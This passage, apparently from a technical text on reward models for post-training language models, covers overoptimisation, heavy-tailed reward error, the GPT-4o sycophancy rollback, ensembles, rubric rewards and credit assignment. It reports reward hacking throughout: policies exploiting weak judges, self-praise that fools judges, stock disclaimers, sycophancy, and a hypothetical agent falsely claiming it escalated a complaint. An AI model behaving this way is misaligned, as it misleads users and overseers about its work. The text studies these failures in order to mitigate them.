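The models in those experiments are old, but the basic pattern has held up. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with ordinary language-model judges earned higher and higher rewards from those judges while their scores from a gold-standard judge began to fall.

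Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the peak gold score for each. The peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only 40%.

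In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL divergence at which to stop should grow in proportion to log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of only about 2.3. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The researchers only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, rather than training a policy.

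Larger policies may sometimes exploit a reward model sooner than smaller ones. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of several sizes to write stories. With judges that reasoned before choosing, the four-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the eight-billion-parameter one around step 130. An older result from Gao and colleagues suggested otherwise, because their policies with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters peaked at about the same KL divergence.

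Optimising against a flawed reward model doesn't always make the true quality of responses rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that scores every response too high by the same amount. This proxy still ranks all responses correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Errors can do harm when they favour particular responses that optimisation can find.

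### When a KL penalty fails

The usual defence against over-optimising the reward model is a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't give a better gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, though they warned that this could depend on their training settings.

Too strong a penalty also lowers quality. Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the weakest penalty gave the best stories according to their gold judge. They had probably not trained long enough for a weak penalty to do damage.

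*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that in some cases no KL penalty is strong enough. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is an error. The result depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Huge errors are then rare, but much more common than under a bell curve.

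If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy π with

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] > M \quad\text{and}\quad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) < \varepsilon$$

where π₀ is the base model. This policy can earn an enormous reward while staying almost identical to the base model. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, a policy so close to the base model can't be much better than it, so nearly all of the extra reward is error.

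For example, if the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the base model writes a response with an error above 10,000 once in a trillion attempts. A policy that writes such a response once in 1,000 attempts, but otherwise behaves like the base model, increases the average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.001 × log(10⁹), or 0.02. If the policy instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 attempts, the reward still rises by at least 10, and the divergence falls to 0.0003. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, producing errors above 10,000 once in 1,000 attempts would require a divergence of about 50,000.

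For the refund agent, this would mean behaving normally in 999 out of 1,000 conversations and, in the other, sending a string that the preference model scores far too high. The agent would look excellent if judged by its average reward or KL divergence.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase the reward and the divergence together. The theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that its average under the base model is finite. A model with a limited output length can write only finitely many strings, so its rewards can't be truly heavy-tailed, though they can come close enough over the range that matters.

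Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings that the model would score too highly. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A stronger search might find strings that raise the average reward more.

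Kwa and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If neither quality nor error is heavy-tailed, the two are independent, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Gao's curves turn downwards, so at least one of these conditions must have failed. Kwa and colleagues suspect it was independence. If a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre replies, the highest scores will go to mediocre replies that the model overrates.

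Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it also ignores real differences above the cap. A cap would be a bad choice for an agent that trades shares, where a few huge gains and losses matter most, but it should do little harm to the refund agent. It doesn't help, though, if the reward model scores false promises higher than honest refusals.

### When people prefer the wrong reply

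In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

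OpenAI mainly suspected that GPT-4o had become more sycophantic because of a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this signal and the update's other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

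Adding a reasonable signal, such as user feedback, can make the reward favor a flattering answer over an honest one. In a hypothetical example, the honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, and the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

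OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report testing it by retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. But its account of why nobody stopped the release is convincing. The company had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI followed the trial results. The trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so it was likely to miss the sycophancy too.

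Gao's experiments can't capture this kind of failure, because the gold model was right by definition. Real people's comparisons can be wrong, and more ratings from customers who liked a false promise would only reinforce the reward model's high scores for false promises.

### Fresh comparisons during training

When the reward model scores the policy's new replies wrongly because its training data included none of them, developers can add some. After a round of training, they collect comparisons of the new policy's replies, update the reward model and train the policy again. If the policy has started writing 1,000-word apologies by then, people can reject them in the comparisons.

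Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, but going from three to four would add only 0.29βd. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds with small models and a gold model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the gains came within three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

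Training details made a large difference. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was most reliable, because over-optimised policies were hard to repair. A developer who notices the refund agent making false promises should probably fix the reward and retrain the agent from an earlier version.

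### Ensembles and the errors their members share

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that a reply can't succeed by fooling just one of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in Gao's type of experiment. The simplest rule takes the average. A more cautious one takes the lowest score, and a third subtracts a penalty when the models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

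$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average is over the models' scores r, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Three models might score a false promise at 2, 2 and −1. The average is 1 and the minimum is −1, while the formula with β = 1 gives almost exactly 0. A large β brings the result closer to the average and a small one brings it closer to the minimum.

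All of these rules depend on the models making different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average error of J models:

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \frac{\sigma^2\,\big[\,1 + (J-1)\,\rho\,\big]}{J}$$

Here σ² is the variance of one model's error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every reward model learned from customers who liked false promises, they will all give false promises high scores, and the similarity of those scores will be mistaken for a sign that they are reliable. Finding the error takes outside evidence, such as the shop's refund records.

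*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that an ensemble of n unbiased reward models approaches the best possible result at a rate of 1/√n, but if the models share flaws, some reward hacking remains however many are used. In Wolf's experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was hardly better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, though, both averaging and taking the minimum came close to matching a single model trained on all the comparisons.

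### Reward models that reason first

A standard reward model outputs a score directly. A *reasoning reward model* writes an analysis before giving its verdict. For the refund agent, this analysis could include checking the reply against the shop's policy. Writing an analysis first often helps on fixed test sets. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that its 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 84.2 across three benchmarks, compared with 78.8 for the best model that only outputs a score, which had 70 billion parameters. The larger model scored higher on one of the three.

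A judge that does better on a fixed test doesn't always train a better policy. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that gave only the answer "A" or "B" with judges that also reasoned. The smaller judges were trained on story pairs labelled by a "gold" judge, a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from votes on Reddit stories. On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often. Each judge was then used to train a policy by repeatedly choosing the better of two new stories. In seven of eight settings, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, or about two wins in every three comparisons.

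Even within one training run, a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it would train a policy. A reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. Developers should therefore choose a reward model by training a policy with it, at least on a small scale. They should also consider a larger reward model, since a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge gave the best results with a four-billion-parameter policy.

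This evidence is too weak to conclude that reasoning makes judges worse for training. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, and the gold judge was itself an answer-only model from the same family, so it may have shared the answer-only judges' preferences. A different model compared 80 pairs of the resulting stories and chose the answer-only side in 42, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the answer-only judge began with the same line, and the gold judge still rated them highly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* also reports the opposite result, with falling gold scores as a weakness of ordinary judges compared with reasoning ones.

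*RRC* (2026) has reasoning reward models rank responses instead of giving each one a number, and reports more accurate and reliable rewards across six benchmarks. Ranking suits GRPO, which depends only on how the attempts in a group compare with one another.

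## Scoring against written criteria

A preference model's score doesn't show whether the refund agent's reply scored well because it was honest, polite or long. The shop could instead write down what a good reply should do and have a judge check each point. A list of such criteria, each with a weight, is called a *rubric*, a term borrowed from education. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) says that a rubric's criteria should be explicit, organised, separable and checkable. A criterion like "offers a remedy that the policy permits" can apply to replies that nobody foresaw.

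### From criteria to a reward

A rubric becomes a reward in four steps:

1. Write a list of criteria for each prompt. Give each one a positive weight if the reply should do it and a negative weight if the reply should avoid it.
2. Let the model write a group of replies.
3. Show the judge the prompt, a reply and the criteria, and have it mark each criterion as met or not.
4. Combine the marks into one number and use it as the reward in GRPO.

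Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks like this:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. A reply earns w_k for meeting a criterion with a positive weight and |w_k| for avoiding what a criterion with a negative weight describes, so the reward runs from 0 to 1.

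Suppose the customer at 35 days gets this reply: "I'm so sorry, but we can only refund purchases within 14 days. I really want to make this right for you."

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the shop can't refund this purchase | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Offers a remedy that the policy permits | 3 | No | 0 |
| Promises a refund | −4 | No | 4 |

The reply earns 9 of 12 points, a reward of 0.75. If the judge mistakes the second sentence for an offer of a remedy, the reward rises to 1. A reply that actually offers a free repair also earns 1, so training no longer favors it over the first reply.

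*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts points for bad behaviour and divides by the positive weights only. This reply would then score 5/8, and an empty reply would score 0 instead of 4/12. The choice between the two scoring methods makes no difference in GRPO if each group's rewards are divided by their standard deviation, because the two scores for any one prompt differ only by a constant shift and scale.

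Because a rubric gives partial credit, GRPO can learn even from a group of replies that would all fail a pass-or-fail check. Marks also carry more information than preferences. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one can work out a preference between two replies from their marks, but not the marks from the preference.

### Trials in medicine and science

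Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested the method on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. They used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B for each domain, with 16 answers to each prompt. Given a reference answer, o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote about seven or eight criteria per question, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers against these criteria.

The judge used the criteria in two ways. In the *explicit* version, it marked each criterion and a formula added up the weights. In the *implicit* version, it read the whole list and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10. The baselines included a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without criteria and one that also saw the reference answer.

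The medical test was 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. The science test was GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. These are the scores in percent, with GPT-4o's criteria where the criteria were specific to each question:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
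| Judge's score, no criteria | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Judge's score, with reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Four general criteria for all questions | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Specific criteria, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Specific criteria, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The headline 28% gain on HealthBench is the relative difference between scores of 31.9 and 24.9. On GPQA, the best result was 38.6, with o3-mini's criteria, but repeated runs of that model varied by about four points. Using the rubric worked only slightly better than showing the judge the reference answer, as might be expected, since the models that wrote the criteria had seen the same answer. HealthBench also uses criteria similar to those used in training, so it may favor a model trained on rubrics.

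Rubrics helped a weak judge most. In a separate test on medical questions, replacing a plain score with the implicit method raised the trained model's result from 22.0% to 26.7% when the judge had 7 billion parameters. When the judge had 14 billion parameters, the gain was only 0.1 percentage points.

The explicit version did worse than the implicit one, and a medical example shows one possible reason. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe starting dose is about 150. The rubric marks both the formula and the safe dose as "essential", which the instructions for writing rubrics define as necessary for an answer to be valid. But in a weighted sum, an answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly and recommends the full 780 still earns about a third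 of the points. The refund agent's database reward multiplied its checks together, so failing one made the whole reward zero. A designer could treat essential criteria the same way, but answers that missed one would then get no partial credit.

### Who writes the criteria

Experts know what matters, but their time is expensive. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. The scientists who wrote rubrics for Rezaei and colleagues averaged 18 criteria per problem. A short general list would be much cheaper, but in another of Gunjal's experiments, a model trained on general criteria scored 29.0% on HealthBench, while one trained on specific criteria scored 37.2%.

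Language models can write specific criteria cheaply, and the criteria are better when the model is given a reference answer. A model trained on criteria that o3-mini wrote with the reference answer scored 35.9% on HealthBench, against 32.4% when o3-mini wrote them without it. The size of the model writing the criteria had a modest effect. Without reference answers, training on GPT-4o's criteria gave a score of 34.2%, and training on a seven-billion-parameter model's criteria gave 31.9%.

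A model working from the question alone tends to leave gaps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, give the example of a rubric for "What is the capital of France?" that checks only whether the answer is Paris. An answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method looks for such gaps before training starts:

1. A model writes a first rubric for the prompt.
2. An attacker, also a language model, writes a bad answer that should meet every criterion.
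3. The judge marks it. If it gets full marks, a separate model checks that the flaw is real and serious.
4. Another model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
5. If the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria have survived, the new rubric replaces the old one.
6. Repeat for up to seven rounds, stopping after three without a revision.

The rubrics were tested on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when the extra answers were not attempts to fool the rubric. Training with the revised rubrics also produced the best model in 13 of 15 comparisons.

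For the refund agent, an attacker might write a reply that meets all three criteria but falsely claims that the agent has passed the complaint to a manager. The shop could then add a criterion about false claims before training. But the attacker gets only a few tries per prompt, while reinforcement learning involves thousands, so the agent may still find a gap that the attacker missed.

### Changing the criteria during training

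Criteria written in advance can't cover habits the model hasn't developed yet. Rezaei and colleagues cite models that learned to praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the judge. Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria as training proceeds. Before each update, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turns differences the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, and after removing duplicates it typically adds about eight.

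Their theory bounds the harm that missing criteria can do. If g_U is the update that the true reward would produce and g_R is the one that the rubric produces, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

The square root measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and the sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers the bound. But the proof assumes that every criterion already in the rubric belongs there, and o3-mini could add a bad one.

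OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8% over training with fixed human-written rubrics alone. Rezaei and colleagues say that rubrics tend to neglect undesirable behaviour, but they instruct o3-mini to give every new criterion a positive weight. The method can therefore penalise self-praise only by rewarding answers that avoid it.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, start with all the criteria written but introduce them one at a time. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short stories, using 13 criteria that range from following the prompt to originality. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model. Training works like this:

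1. The model writes eight stories for one prompt.
2. For each criterion introduced so far, the judge compares every pair of stories.
3. A story's score on a criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats.
4. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally.
5. After every 100 updates, the next criterion joins.

With k criteria in use (k > 1), the reward for story y is

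$$R(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,W_k(y) + \frac{1}{2(k-1)} \sum_{m=1}^{k-1} W_m(y)$$

where W_m(y) is its score on criterion m. With three criteria in use, a story that beats five of its seven rivals on the newest and two and three on the older ones gets a reward of 0.54.

The interval of 100 updates comes from a test with single criteria. The model kept improving on the criterion it was trained on, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at around 100 updates and then fell.

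On a fiction benchmark judged by GPT-5.2, the model trained with a changing rubric beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, while a model trained on the whole fixed rubric at once won 57.5%. Gains from the fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred updates, but the changing rubric was still producing gains after 1,000. Three professional annotators also preferred stories from the model trained with the changing rubric to the original's in 70.5% of comparisons.

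Staging the criteria explains only part of the improvement. Pairwise comparison with all 13 criteria from the start reached 69.6%, while staged criteria without pairwise comparison reached only 55.7%. Staging mattered more on HealthBench, where the full method improved the original model's score by 14.6%, staged criteria alone by 13.4%, and a fixed rubric by 8.3%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to check, so a judge can score one answer reliably without comparing it to another. The order of the criteria seems unimportant, since three random orders did at least as well as the planned one on the fiction benchmark.

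Judging each criterion separately gives a clearer signal. A single verdict that weighs 13 criteria equally carries roughly 1/169 as much information about any one of them as a verdict on that criterion alone, as long as neither comparison is lopsided. But separate judging requires many comparisons. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons per prompt.

This weighting could be dangerous for the refund agent. The first criterion's weight falls from 100% to 1/24, or about 4%. In the HealthBench version, factual correctness came first and avoiding harmful advice came second, so both ended at about 4%. A shop using this method should give honesty a fixed share of the reward.

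### When the judge gives undeserved credit

All of these methods need a judge that marks the criteria correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues measured what happens when the judge makes mistakes. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,800 science prompts, using criteria from a large model-written collection. In each domain they ran the same training twice, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a more expensive open model from OpenAI.

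A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which played no part in training, then marked the same answers against the same criteria. The judges agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human experts usually agree with one another, so they are a good but fallible reference.

The main measure is the *exploitation rate*. It looks only at criteria that the model has just learned to satisfy, according to the training judge, and asks how many of these credits the panel rejects:

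$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test prompts. N_k is 1 if the training judge credits criterion k at checkpoint t but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint, 25 updates earlier. J_k is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion. If ten criteria of equal weight are newly credited and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. A credit doesn't count as wrong if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure tends to underestimate the rate of wrong credits.

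| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28% |

An inaccurate judge will credit some criteria by chance at one checkpoint and not at the next, and these flips count as new credits, so the 39% rate at the first checkpoint doesn't mean that the model was already exploiting the judge. The rise to 65% is better evidence of exploitation, though it could also happen if real improvements became rare while chance errors continued.

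Other scores show that the answers got worse. With the weak judge, the panel's average reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by update 250, then fell to 0.36 by update 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising. The HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at update 200, then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of the gain by the paper's own scores, though the paper reports a quarter. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. With the weak judge in medicine, the exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

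The weak judge's errors were not random but followed patterns that a model could learn. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and sorted the descriptions into three kinds of error:

- **Partial compound** (36.0%): the criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. A criterion might require the agent to explain the 14-day limit and offer a remedy, and the judge credits a reply that only explains the limit.
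- **Implicit as explicit** (34.6%): the judge credits something that the reply never states. If the criterion requires the agent to say that no refund has been issued, the judge might infer this from a general description of the policy.
- **Imprecise verification** (29.4%): the judge accepts something related to what the criterion asks for. The criterion might require an offer of store credit, and the judge accepts a discount on the next purchase.

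The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the different kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The judges already had instructions to withhold credit unless every part of a criterion was met, so repeating the instruction probably won't help much. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should help more, because each would have only one part to check.

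### Detecting the problem without a panel

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also propose a measure that needs only the model in training and the rubric, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how far the model's ordinary answers are from those it would write if it could see the criteria:

1. Put the rubric into the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
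2. Compute the average log-probability per token of each answer, given these instructions. Call this ℓ_cond.
3. Remove the rubric and compute the same average for the same answer. Call this ℓ_prompt.
4. Average the difference over all the answers:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\,\big[\,\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{cond}}\,\big]$$

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the model now writes much the same without seeing the rubric as it would with it.

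In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 updates of the panel reward's peak. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in mid-training. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it couldn't serve as a warning. In the weak-judge medical runs at three model sizes, stopping when the gap peaked would have left the panel's reward at most 0.13 percentage points below its best. Stopping when the training reward peaked would have left it between 0.45 and 1.81 points below. The gap's peak is therefore a good stopping point, but stopping there would have avoided only a small loss in these runs.

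In the same test, the medical model scored 0.75 with the panel before any training when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, it never scored above 0.38 in the weak-judge run, even after training. So the model could already write answers that met most of the criteria, but it couldn't predict which criteria each rubric would contain.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

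Even with the strong judge, a higher rubric score did not always mean a better answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference panel compare the base model with the final medical model on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the base model on 78.4%. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7:

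| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The balance of the criteria may explain this. Criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Those that rewarded answers for avoiding errors or other faults made up only 8.6%. A designer who can list the facts that a good answer should contain still can't list all the ways in which an answer can mislead.

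After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria that called for including something, up from 27.6%, but its score on criteria that called for avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the panel's rating for safety fell slightly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can meet such criteria by adding stock warnings without reasoning about safety.

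The longer answers also contained more false claims, seemingly mainly because the model said more. Across checkpoints, answers that met more of the criteria for including things tended to make more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher. This evidence is correlational, and nobody retrained the model with a better-balanced rubric to test whether this fixed the problem.

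The 78.4% figure probably overstates how much worse the trained model was. When judging without the rubric, the panel was instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which favours the base model. No doctors compared the two models' answers. The trained model did much better than the base model on HealthBench's criteria, which doctors wrote, though 76% of the weight in those criteria also goes to including things. A reader who wants every possible cause of a symptom might prefer the trained model's longer answers. But those answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims, so most patients would probably be better off with the shorter ones.

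### Fixing the judge or fixing the rubric

Re-marking the same answers with a stronger judge reveals judging errors. The remedies are a better judge and criteria that each cover one thing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also compares the training judge with a stronger one to look for reward hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) explore using an agent to find when hacking begins from the training logs.

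A stronger judge can't find what the rubric leaves out if it marks only the listed criteria. Suppose the refund agent states the 14-day limit, offers a free repair, promises no refund and falsely adds that it has passed the complaint to a manager. A perfect judge using the three original criteria gives this reply 12 out of 12. Somebody has to judge the whole reply without the rubric to find the problem. The shop can then add a criterion, "claims an action that the agent did not take", with a weight of −6. The false reply now scores 12/18, or 0.67, and an honest version still scores 1.

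It isn't clear how well this works in general. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding negative criteria, changing the weights or updating the rubric during training, but they tested none of these. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria for common mistakes did not lower their model's HealthBench score. They suspect that the model-written criteria for mistakes were too vague, because writing good ones requires predicting how a model will fail. HealthBench may also be a poor test of such criteria, since most of its weight is on criteria that reward including something. The gains from *RubricArmor* and OnlineRubrics are more encouraging, because in both methods new criteria are based on actual answers.

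If a shop can make only one improvement, a stronger judge is probably the better choice. In Mahmoud's experiments, it cut the fall in overall quality, as rated without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. For the refund agent, the judge also needs the record of the agent's tool calls, because the conversation alone doesn't show whether the agent passed the complaint to a manager.

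## Dividing the score among the steps of a long task

The refund agent may write twenty messages before a check, a reward model or a rubric scores the conversation. That single score doesn't show which messages helped or hurt the outcome. Working out how much each step contributed is the problem of *credit assignment*. GRPO doesn't address this problem. It credits every token in an attempt equally, so it discourages even the good messages in a failed conversation.

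### One useful turn among three

Suppose somebody could tell, after each turn, how likely a conversation was to end well. The customer at 35 days starts out angry, and only 20% of such conversations succeed. The agent then takes three turns:

| Agent's message | Chance of success afterwards | Change | GRPO's advantage if the conversation succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the 14-day limit | 0.20 | 0 | +2 |
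| Asks what is wrong and learns of a fault that the shop repairs free | 0.70 | +0.50 | +2 |
| Apologises at great length | 0.65 | −0.05 | +2 |

The question deserves nearly all the credit, but GRPO rewards all three messages equally. If two of the ten attempts in a group succeed, each message gets +2 when the conversation succeeds and −0.5 when it fails, including the question.

The *value* V(s) of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, it equals the chance of success. The credit for a turn is then

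$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where r_t is any reward that arrives during the turn and γ, the discount factor, is 1 in this example.

Uniform credit is still right on average. A useless message, which leaves the chance of success at 20%, gets +2 a fifth of the time and −0.5 otherwise, which averages zero. The question averages 1.25, because 70% of conversations containing it succeed. But the credit for a single useless message has a standard deviation of 1, so training needs many conversations to distinguish it from the question.

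Misplaced credit is common in practice. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) studied early training on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. They found that about 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress and about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not.

A designer can assign credit to the whole attempt, to each turn or to each token. Credit for the whole attempt requires no estimates of value. Credit for each turn can distinguish one message from another, but it treats all the words in a message alike. Credit for each token can pick out the decisive words, but it requires far more estimates. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ALFWorld attempt can run to 50 turns and over 20,000 tokens.

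### Why a token is not a short turn

Commands may differ only in their last word, as "walk to kitchen" and "walk to bedroom" do. If training raises the probability of the right command as a whole, much of the increase may go to "walk to", which the wrong commands share. Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, therefore wanted to credit each token separately. They showed that the obvious method, treating every token as an action, changes the task.

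Training for long tasks often discounts later rewards, for instance by 5% per step, so that quick success is worth more than slow success. If each token is a step, the discount also applies inside each action. Some of Wen's agents wrote programs of up to 128 tokens. At a 5% discount, a reward of 1 for a 128-token program is worth 0.95^127, or about 0.0015, at its first token. The discount also makes a long program worth less than a short one that does the same thing.

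Their correction, which they built into PPO under the name POAD, discounts only between actions. For an action *a* of n tokens, the critic (the network that estimates values) learns these targets:

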